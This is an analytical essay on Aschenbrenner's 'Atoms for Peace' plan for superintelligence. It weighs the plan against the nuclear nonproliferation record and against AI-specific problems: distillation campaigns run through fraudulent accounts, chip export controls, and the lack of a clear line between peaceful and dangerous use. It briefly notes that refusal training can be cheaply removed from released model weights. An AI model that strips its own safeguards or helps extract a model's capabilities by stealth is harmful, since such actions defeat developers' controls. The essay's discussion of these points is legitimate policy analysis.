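# Aschenbrenner's Atoms for Peace proposal: sharing the benefits of superintelligence in exchange for nonproliferation

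## What did Aschenbrenner propose?

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, proposed that a US-led coalition of democracies build superintelligence first and then share its peaceful benefits with countries that agree not to build their own. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. He modeled the offer on Atoms for Peace, a program President Eisenhower announced in December 1953, under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries on conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957, to promote peaceful nuclear uses and check that they stay peaceful. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states renounce nuclear weapons and keep a right to civilian nuclear technology, followed in 1968. Aschenbrenner gave the AI version of this bargain only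 a few paragraphs of a book-length essay. He said more about it in a podcast interview from the same month, Dwarkesh Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, and some terms appear only there.

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, graduated from Columbia at 19 and worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. When the essay came out, he was starting an investment firm to bet on AGI. According to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026), the firm's fund lost most of its value in July 2026 and then made a $400 million bet by early August. He has since explored plans to rebuild the fund, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

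The offer rests on Aschenbrenner's forecast that superintelligence would arrive by 2030 and give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. That would roughly mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the cognitive work of a skilled human across most fields. Hundreds of millions of copies would then automate AI research and make a decade of progress in algorithms in about a year. To illustrate the military advantage, the essay's chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 dead and killed between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expected a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to give as large an advantage. He thought it would probably be enough even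 against a nuclear-armed rival, since better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable the rival's submarines and missile launchers.

Aschenbrenner argued that no government would leave superintelligence to a startup. He expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, more likely as a joint venture with AI labs and cloud companies than through outright nationalization. This was more a prediction than a wish. His proposal to share the benefits of superintelligence is advice on what the government project should do with its lead.

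### The inner coalition

Aschenbrenner wanted two tiers of partners. The first was a tight alliance of democracies that would develop superintelligence together. Britain would bring DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab; Japan and South Korea would bring their place in the chip supply chain; and other NATO members would add industrial capacity. The allies would also check Washington's power. When Patel pressed him on what would restrain a government that held superintelligence, he first named the involvement of other countries.

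His model here is the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which Roosevelt and Churchill signed in secret on August 19 to pool their work on the atomic bomb. The two governments promised never to use the weapon against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties without each other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, would agree on the work program and allocate scarce materials.

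Aschenbrenner's summary of the pact leaves out its fourth article, which covers sharing benefits. In it, Britain accepted that the US president would set the terms for any postwar industrial or commercial gains, and Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered fair. The partnership soured quickly after the war. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, recounts Prime Minister Attlee's argument that Britain had voluntarily given up atomic work at home during the war and now deserved American help with its own program. President Truman answered that the "full and effective cooperation" he had agreed to in November 1945 covered basic science and did not oblige him to hand over designs for a plutonium reactor. A new arrangement replaced the pact on January 7, 1948, but Arneson concedes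 that the United States still shared less than Britain wanted, largely because of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Since even the closest ally, in the tightest tier, had trouble getting the benefits it wanted, anyone joining an AI version would do well to ask for different terms on sharing them.

### The wider offer, and the one for China

The second tier is the benefit-sharing offer, which would go to a broad group of countries, including non-democracies. The coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and commit not to use it offensively against countries that accept. In return, those countries would refrain from pursuing their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about how they deploy AI systems, and accept restrictions on dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military uses). Aschenbrenner hoped this would weaken the incentive to race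 and bring many states "under a US-led umbrella."

The pledge of no offensive use extends the first article of the Quebec Agreement to countries in the wider tier. Aschenbrenner offers them nothing like the second article, so they would have no say over whether the coalition used superintelligence against a third party.

Aschenbrenner repeatedly used the United Arab Emirates as his example in the interview. American companies were then looking at building large data centers in the Gulf, and he thought this reckless because the host government could steal a model's weights (the trained parameters, in effect a copy of the system) or seize the chips. He saw some merit in the counterargument that the UAE, if turned away, would take its money to China, and he offered benefit-sharing as his answer. The UAE could use AI products, run Meta's recommendation engines or run last-generation models, but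 it would have no "seat at the AGI table." Later he compared the deal for such countries to the NPT. They would do no "crazy military stuff" and would get help with civilian applications.

He also expected companies to keep releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about two years behind the frontier, as long as defenses had kept up with what those models could do. He valued this as a way to spread the technology's benefits, but it is a weak inducement to accept the deal, because a country that refused could download the same models.

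Aschenbrenner would have the United States make a different offer to China and other adversaries, and only once "it becomes clear that the US will decisively win." By then they would know they could not win and would have little choice but to negotiate. The coalition would also have a reason to bargain, since a cornered rival might try to sabotage its project by force. In the essay, the coalition offers adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee not to interfere in their affairs. In exchange, it gets safety norms and a nonproliferation regime, under which no further states or groups would acquire the technology. Speaking to Patel, Aschenbrenner also called this offer "an Atoms for Peace arrangement" and repeated the pledge not to use superintelligence against the other side. He added a new term, under which China could keep an agreed ratio of compute, the processing power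 that trains and runs AI models, "enforced with opposing AIs or whatever."

The UAE would give up frontier AI altogether, but under that last term China would apparently keep some capability, up to a ceiling. China's deal therefore looks more like a US–Soviet arms treaty than the terms a non-nuclear state accepts under the NPT. Aschenbrenner gave no number for the ratio, and his other remarks make it hard to infer one. Earlier in the interview, he was alarmed by the prospect of Gulf states seizing a quarter of all compute, because a three-to-one advantage "is not that great of a ratio" and the smaller share might still run 33 million AI scientists, perhaps enough to design new bioweapons. China's allowance would presumably have to be smaller than that. In a footnote to the essay, he also lists the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which fixed ratios of warship tonnage, among his examples of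 disarmament that made matters less stable.

### Why the lead has to come first

Aschenbrenner argued against negotiating with China before either side has superintelligence. He called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful," reasoning that any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see that falling months behind might mean falling behind for good. His objection is based on the risk of breakout, a sudden dash by one party to acquire the forbidden capability before the others can respond.

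Aschenbrenner argued that an agreement is stable when the parties keep enough in reserve that none can gain much by cheating. His example was nuclear arms control, which by his rough figures took the superpowers from 60,000 weapons to 10,000 in the 1980s. If one side then cheated and built up to 20,000, it would gain almost nothing, because the other could still destroy it. A rogue state that built its first weapon would be unwelcome, but it could not overpower either superpower. If the agreement had gone to zero, however, the first country to build a bomb would have everyone else at its mercy. Every party would know this, so each would have a motive to cheat before another did.

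Fast-moving technology has the same effect as very low numbers. Aschenbrenner's example was Germany's crash program to build the Luftwaffe when other European states had disarmed and had no modern air forces to oppose it. AI would be worse, because if two close rivals agreed to slow down just before reaching AGI, either could secretly let its systems start improving themselves, and a three-month head start might be decisive.

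Patel replied that a data center drawing 100 gigawatts is visible from space and cannot move, and that a cruise missile could destroy it, so a cheat might be caught and stopped in time. Aschenbrenner took this as evidence of how dangerous the period would be. The side that was behind would be tempted to strike first, and the leader might have to protect its data centers with nuclear threats, as Eisenhower and Kennedy had protected West Berlin. He may be right, but this does not refute Patel's point about detection. If large clusters are easy to find and hit, breakout is riskier than the warhead analogy implies, and a treaty between rivals is less hopeless. Much depends on whether the decisive step needs a giant cluster and whether a few months are enough.

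If Aschenbrenner is right about both, the case for a lead follows. A country two years behind cannot win by cheating for three months. The leader can also "cash in" part of its margin, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are under control. He thought a two-month lead would leave no room for this.

At 10,000 warheads, both sides could retaliate. Under Aschenbrenner's plan only the coalition could, so the weaker party's security would depend on the coalition keeping its promises, which Patel doubted would be credible. Small-scale cheating could also be dangerous despite the coalition's lead, whereas one extra warhead was harmless. Aschenbrenner warned that Russia could still produce bioweapons and drone swarms with much smaller clusters, so he wanted the other states to stay out of superintelligence entirely rather than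 merely stay behind.

### The appeal to history

Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States must lead and use its lead "to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world." He said it had done this with nuclear weapons by offering help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology in exchange for a nonproliferation regime, backed ultimately by American military power. He called this the only path "shown to work." He told Patel, more loosely, that the nuclear deal had worked and that things could have gone much worse.

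The essay supports the claim with a link to a blog post, Marginal Revolution's *The Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty and existential AGI risk* (2023). The post describes the NPT as relatively successful and attributes this largely to American strength: the nuclear arsenal, a powerful conventional military, and de facto control of SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. It gives two options for AI: letting the United States get a lead and then enforce "OK enough" norms on everyone else, or a collusive agreement among all nations to halt development, wholly or in part. It presents the first as obviously better but does not argue for it.

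The post never mentions civilian assistance. It supports the coercive half of Aschenbrenner's sentence but not the other half, the idea that sharing reactors and know-how persuaded countries to show restraint. The word "only" is too strong even by his own account, because he described the arms control of the 1980s to Patel as very successful, and those agreements were between near-equals, with no winner dictating terms.

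### What the plan leaves open

Aschenbrenner never lists the benefits. He mentions AI products and older models for the UAE and, in the interview, a "slice of the galaxy" for China, but he says little about benefits between these extremes, such as medicines, energy or income. He is also vague about when countries would receive the benefits. In the essay, private companies develop the civilian uses of superintelligence once "the initial peril has passed," so a country that signed early would give up its own project immediately but wait for most of the benefits.

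Aschenbrenner says even less about verification. He cites the IAEA as a model but does not describe an inspectorate or say who would count chips or examine a training run in a country that had signed. When Patel doubted that the promises would be credible, Aschenbrenner answered that "you'll have AIs to help you enforce stuff," but he did not say whose AIs they would be or why the other side would trust them.

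Aschenbrenner only hints at how violators would be treated. American military power stands behind the regime, and the government project would have to keep Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to build new weapons. He also told Patel that the United States should be working on a Stuxnet for the Chinese project, a reference to the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. He sets out no procedure for establishing a breach and no scale of penalties, so a state considering the offer could not tell whether it would lose access to AI services or have its data centers attacked if it broke the rules. He also leaves it unclear where sabotage against China would stop and the promised non-interference would begin.

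Patel asked why the owners of superintelligence, with robot factories and technology decades ahead of everyone else's, would trade with people who had nothing they needed. Aschenbrenner called economic distribution "a whole other issue" and said, "I don't know. That'll be rough." Patel's question was about everyone outside the project, including Americans. Foreign governments would be in a weaker position than American citizens, who can vote.

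## Did sharing civilian nuclear technology limit the spread of the bomb?

Aschenbrenner claims that countries gave up the bomb in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. Eisenhower did not propose this exchange when he announced the program in his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the UN General Assembly on December 8, 1953. He proposed that the governments "principally involved," which had to include the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allot it to medicine, agriculture and power generation. Eisenhower set no conditions for the countries that would receive it, and he saw it as an advantage that the plan could start without a worldwide inspection system.

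Eisenhower's main worry was the Soviet arsenal. According to Sokolski's *The Curious Endurance of Atoms for Peace* (2024), a panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer had warned him early that year that the Soviets would soon be able to knock out a hundred of the largest American cities in a surprise attack. In August the Soviet Union tested a 400-kiloton bomb, about 25 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Eisenhower hoped to get the Soviets to give up so much fissile material that they could never build an arsenal large enough for such an attack. Lewis Strauss, his top nuclear official, doubted that the deposits would be big enough to matter. The two governments never made the joint contributions, and both arsenals kept growing.

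In place of the bank, Washington made deals with individual countries, supplying research reactors, fuel and training for peaceful use. The agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann writes in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that the United States helped Iran from 1957 to 1979 partly to shore up their alliance and to influence Iranian oil pricing. The help included a research reactor, enriched uranium to fuel it, and "hot cells," shielded rooms where technicians can separate plutonium. Between 1988 and 1992, Iran used fuel pellets from that reactor in secret experiments to extract plutonium.

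### The exchange in the 1968 treaty

The bargain Aschenbrenner has in mind was made in the NPT, fifteen years after the speech. The treaty divides its members into states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and everyone else. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Under Article II, the rest promise not to acquire them. Article III obliges the non-nuclear states to accept IAEA safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. It also makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports to those states. Article IV contains the benefits. It affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to help others develop it if they can. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament but sets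 no deadline.

Article IV was a large concession. Countries have read it as covering enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that fissions easily, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both have civilian uses, but they are also the two ways to make bomb material. A member can therefore come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon without breaking the treaty, as Carl Robichaud put it in *Asterisk* (2023).

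Several of the countries most interested in a bomb declined the offer. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out at first, as did France and China, which already had nuclear weapons. Suppliers would still sell to holdouts, which reduced what they lost by refusing. The United States waited until 1978 to make its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's facilities, and the other main suppliers did not follow until 1992.

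### India's reactor

India's case shows what could go wrong before those rules existed. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so the reactor could run on natural uranium and India did not need to import enriched fuel. India promised to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, but neither agreement provided for IAEA inspections.

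CIRUS, a modest research reactor that started up in 1960, could produce roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. It had a thermal power of 40 megawatts. Producing one megawatt of heat for one day takes the fission of about one gram of uranium, and in a reactor of this type the spare neutrons convert other uranium atoms into roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium. A year at full power is 40 × 365 = 14,600 megawatt-days, which gives about 13 kg. Reactors stop for refueling and repairs, so a more realistic figure is 8 to 9 kg a year, assuming the reactor runs 60 to 70 percent of the time. The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity," the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb.

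India separated the plutonium in its own reprocessing plant and exploded a device in May 1974. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its word. India had not signed the NPT, which would have ruled out that argument because it bans "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons.

India's 1974 test undermined the assumption that countries could safely share the civilian fuel cycle, according to the National Research Council's *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011). The test is good evidence against giving nuclear aid in exchange for a promise without inspections. It is weaker evidence against the NPT bargain, because India never accepted that bargain and suppliers tightened it in response to the test. They drew up a "trigger list" of exports that required safeguards and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. After 1974, the CIA named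 ten countries that might develop nuclear weapons next. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have since built them, and South Africa dismantled its own.

### What the statistics show

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) assembled more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and compared countries that received help with countries that did not. Recipients were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to finish one, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even for help that looked harmless, such as training scientists, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. Brown and Kaplow (2014) reached a similar result for the IAEA's own technical cooperation programs, a core activity of the agency. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), introducing the journal issue that included Brown and Kaplow's study,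 describe its finding as strongly counterintuitive.

These correlations may partly reflect what recipients already intended rather than the effect of the help, because a government that wants the option of a bomb has a reason to sign more agreements and ask for more help.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found much less cause for alarm. He counted a country as having an energy program if it had a power reactor in operation or under construction, and compared countries year by year.

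| | With an energy program | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons program in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programs that produced a bomb, since 1954 | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons program | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of weapons pursuit in which the country faced US sanctions, 1945–2000 | 29% | 8.9% |

Countries that build power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialized, which may help explain why the first row looks bad for energy programs. Once Miller controlled for that, an energy program raised the odds of starting a weapons program by 40 percent, a difference he could not distinguish from zero. That increase would raise the 0.20 percent annual risk in the table to about 0.28 percent. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven. In seven of his nine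 models, energy programs were associated with slightly lower odds. Weapons programs are so rare that these tests could easily miss a moderate effect, as he acknowledges, though they would probably have detected a large one.

The case histories support the same conclusion. Twenty-eight countries had nuclear energy programs and never pursued a weapon. Of the ten that had both energy and weapons programs, only five started the energy program first, and only Argentina had a power reactor running before its weapons program began. Scholars dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb.

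Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann's data includes more than twenty countries that signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors, so his data would count a country whose only reactor was like CIRUS as having no energy program. Most power reactors use ordinary water and need enriched fuel, which few countries make. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had operating nuclear energy programs and only 12 produced the fuel rods. A country that runs such reactors has a lot to lose if its suppliers cut it off. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, so its suppliers had much less leverage over India. Since Atoms for Peace began largely with research reactors and training, Fuhrmann's measure is the better guide to its early years, and Miller's to the power industry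 that came later.

These studies examine whether civilian nuclear technology made weapons more likely in the countries that received it. None directly tests Aschenbrenner's claim, which requires evidence that the offer of technology persuaded countries to give up weapons they would otherwise have built.

### How suppliers used their leverage

Miller's accounts of individual countries come closest to such evidence. Sweden started its nuclear energy program in the late 1940s partly to prepare for building a bomb. By the early 1960s its reactors relied on American heavy water, and using them for weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Sweden then found it cheaper to switch to ordinary-water reactors, which needed enriched uranium from the United States and came with American inspections. Washington kept the price of that uranium low to encourage the switch. India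 had also promised to use American heavy water peacefully, but its CIRUS reactor did not need American fuel.

Taiwan and South Korea both began nuclear energy programs in the 1970s, shortly after starting weapons programs. Taiwan imported more than 80 percent of its energy. At a 1977 meeting, most of the Taiwanese officials present said they had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon supply half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat from the United States, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors unless the South Koreans dropped a planned reprocessing plant. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programs in the late 1970s.

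In these cases civilian technology helped stop the spread of the bomb, but mainly because the United States could take it away. It could also take away much more than fuel. Miller writes that threats to abandon the two countries militarily and to end foreign aid played a key role. He describes all four of his examples (the fourth is Japan) as easy cases because they were American allies or friends.

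### Other reasons so few states have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Robichaud gives civilian aid only a small role in explaining the gap. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. Export controls made a weapon slower and more expensive to build, and sanctions and the threat of force discouraged states further. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may matter more than any of these.

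Bleek and Lorber, in the journal issue that Gartzke and Kroenig introduced, found statistical evidence that security guarantees reduce a country's incentive to build its own bomb. There is no comparable finding for civilian aid.

Enforcement also depended on cooperation between rivals. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes how Russia and China worked with the United States on sanctions and negotiations over Libya, North Korea and Iran, and argues that both pressure and inducements worked better when several powers backed them. That cooperation has since weakened badly. China began pressing for relief from the North Korean sanctions in 2018, and Russia largely stopped helping after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Aschenbrenner credits American power with upholding the nonproliferation regime, but he leaves out how much the United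 States needed Russia and China.

### The case for the bargain, and Sokolski's case against it

A defender of the bargain can reply that civilian technology made these other tools usable. The NPT lets five states keep their nuclear weapons while the rest renounce them. A right to peaceful technology gave the rest something in return, and 191 states have joined. Membership brought inspectors into countries that might otherwise have refused them, and it gave sanctions a legal basis. Safeguards and foreign contractors also make a nuclear program easier to watch, which probably helps explain why American intelligence so rarely underestimated weapons programs in countries with power reactors. But it overestimated them nearly half the time, so the extra visibility also produced false alarms.

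Sokolski, a former Pentagon nonproliferation official, thinks the bargain did more harm than good. He calls peaceful nuclear plants potential "bomb starter kits" and lists many countries that he says used them to make weapons or tried to. The list is weaker evidence than he suggests, partly because it includes Britain and Russia, which both had the bomb before Eisenhower's speech. Sokolski also says that a peaceful reactor came first in France, South Korea, Taiwan and South Africa, but Miller found that all four began their weapons programs before they began building power reactors. Some of Sokolski's examples may still hold if research reactors count, but research reactors don't support his broader case against nuclear power.

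Sokolski's economic argument is harder to answer. Strauss promised electricity "too cheap to meter" in 1954, yet after decades of subsidies nuclear power supplies about 10 percent of the world's electricity, and Sokolski calls new reactors the most expensive way to generate it. If nuclear power was worth so little commercially, some of the governments that sought it may have valued the option to build weapons more than the electricity. The offer would then have appealed most to the countries it was supposed to restrain.

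### How much of the claim survives

The nuclear record supports a narrower claim than Aschenbrenner's. Civilian technology helped restrain countries that came to depend on a supplier, when the supplier attached conditions and was willing to enforce them. Sharing it without conditions did not work, and there is little sign that sharing would have worked without alliances and sanctions. Even dependent countries were not restrained when the supplier had other priorities. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them for geopolitical reasons. South Africa's leaders saw little to gain by giving up the bomb because they expected sanctions to continue anyway over apartheid.

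Later agreements apply some of these lessons. In one that took effect in December 2009, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing and accepted stricter inspections in return for American reactor technology and fuel. Fuhrmann later urged the United States to ask every customer to give up both technologies, but found little enthusiasm in Washington for a universal rule.

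## Can the benefits of AI be shared without sharing the dangerous capability?

The 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates depends on four things that an AI bargain would also need: a benefit separable from the danger (electricity), an input the supplier controls (fuel), a line between permitted and forbidden work (the ban on enrichment and reprocessing), and a way to check compliance (inspections). AI's benefits are fairly separable from its dangers, and advanced chips are a partial substitute for fuel. Drawing a line between permitted and forbidden AI work and checking compliance are much harder.

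### What a supplier could share

Aschenbrenner never listed the benefits, but Cullen O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, did in *Chips for Peace* (2024). He suggested subsidized access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, dedicated capacity for running them, training for local experts, and cash. He wanted recipients to choose among these, partly because many people in poorer countries feel that the IAEA's aid fell short of its promises. He also warned that a badly designed program could let a country leave the agreement and keep what it had received.

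The main candidates differ a good deal on that score:

| What the recipient gets | How far it helps build a rival system | What the supplier can do if the deal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Finished products, such as medicines | Hardly at all | Stop deliveries |
| Money | Indirectly, by paying for engineers and any chips on sale | Stop payments |
| Hosted access to a model | Somewhat, through its answers and the code it writes | Cut off access, but not recover past answers |
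| Older open-weight models | Considerably, as a free starting point behind the frontier | Nothing |
| Advanced chips | Greatly, since they are the scarcest input | Refuse further sales |
| Weights of a frontier model | Almost completely, given enough chips to run it | Nothing |

Medicines are the safest benefit on the list to share, but a country that received only finished products would depend on the coalition to decide which diseases to work on, and would miss most of what AI can do. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, point out that AI, unlike nuclear technology, is useful in almost every sector. This makes AI a more attractive offer than reactors were, but also harder to confine to harmless uses.

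Sharing a model's weights would also share its dangerous capabilities. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but as Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb*, anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove those refusals with a little further training. A developer also can't recall a model after releasing it. Aschenbrenner's two-year delay for open-weight models limits the damage only if two-year-old models are still safe for anyone to have.

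### Hosted access and distillation

The nuclear analogy works best for hosted access, where the model's weights stay in the supplier's data center and customers send requests and get answers. The supplier can log requests, refuse dangerous ones and close accounts. This is a better arrangement than Atoms for Peace, which shipped whole reactors, and is more like selling electricity across a border.

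But a model's answers are also good training material for another model. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and developers train a weaker "student" on the results. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents on the practice for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a report carried by AsiaOne. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them, which gave them 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to teams short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

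A supplier would struggle to spot collection on that scale among the ordinary requests of a whole country. Even much larger efforts can be spread across many accounts. According to Lawfare, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to Chinese labs using 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach.

On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed official accusation so far in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They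 called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it had made their development much faster and cheaper.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of protecting a monopoly in computing power and data, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft but had made no firm commitments.

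People also disagree about how much distillation matters. The same official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Each side has an interest in its answer. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This evidence suggests that hosted access helps a follower stay close to the leader but doesn't obviously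 help it get ahead. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of a year or more, so even a follower that only stayed close would harm his plan.

A treaty would also have to specify which kinds of distillation it prohibits. Beijing promotes the technique as a way to put small, cheap models into factories, which is the sort of peaceful benefit the offer is meant to provide. The US agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. That may be sensible against an anonymous account, but a government whose hospitals relied on the service would want to know that its answers had not been altered.

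Customers can also use hosted models to build rival ones. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. If models become as good at AI research as Aschenbrenner expected, a customer could use one as a research staff. The supplier could forbid such work, but much of AI research is ordinary programming and mathematics, so a strict filter would also block many honest customers. This problem could shrink if more capable models are better at identifying the purpose of a request, but it is too early to count on that.

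### Chips as the new uranium

Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no scarce, essential material equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium. They regard the nonproliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which needs something to withhold. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite export controls, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. If open models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most business and military purposes, governments will have less reason to accumulate controlled chips.

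O'Keefe's plan still relied on controlling chips. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and together deny advanced chips and cloud computing to nonmembers. In 2024 the United States and its allies contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan made about 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands was the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Membership would be open to most states willing to accept the rules, and a state that broke the rules could lose access to hardware and software.

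Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a similar "Secure Chips Agreement". An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. He notes that the AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three companies handle many of the steps in making AI chips.

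Belfield assumes that frontier AI will keep needing more computing power, and says the case for his plan would be much weaker otherwise. He estimated that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. If superintelligence takes a cluster of that size, chip controls could matter a great deal, even if Horowitz and Kahn are right that the controls won't stop weaker models from spreading.

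However, chips have a drawback as leverage because they keep working after a country breaks its promise. A reactor needs new fuel, which is why Taiwan could not ignore Washington's threat to its supply. A chip supplier can refuse to sell the next generation, but that takes time to have an effect, and Aschenbrenner thought a few months could be decisive. Access to chips is also an important reason to join both of these plans, so members would be rewarded with the main ingredient of what they are supposed not to build. Keeping the chips in the supplier's own data centers and selling access would avoid much of this, but the recipient would then depend on the supplier.

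Helen Toner, who directs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, would put the controls further up the supply chain. She told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that the machines for making chips are the real chokepoint. She thought US policy had drifted toward controlling the chips, and that officials had implemented the controls on the machines poorly.

Washington tightened its chip controls again on November 16, 2026, when the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on sales to data centers abroad, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule restricts exports to centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran and Russia, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export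 Restrictions On China* (2026). Exporters will also need licenses for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The purpose is to stop Chinese customers from remotely using data centers in those countries, the Wall Street Journal reported in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). Unlike uranium, a chip can serve a customer in another country without crossing the border. A benefit-sharing offer would presumably be meant to attract several of the countries that now face license requirements.

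### Where to draw the line

Klyman and Piliero think nonproliferation was easier for nuclear technology because there is a clear line between peaceful and military use. A country can run reactors without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium. They argue that AI has no such line, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises involved disagreements about where the line between peaceful and military nuclear technology was, and that governments settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation. The record supports her: the NPT left room for enrichment and reprocessing, while the Emirati agreement ruled them out, though the physics was the same. So governments could still agree on a line for AI even though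 it has no natural one. But nuclear negotiators could argue about measurable quantities, such as kilograms of material and enrichment levels, whereas there is no accepted measure of when an AI model becomes "weapons-grade."

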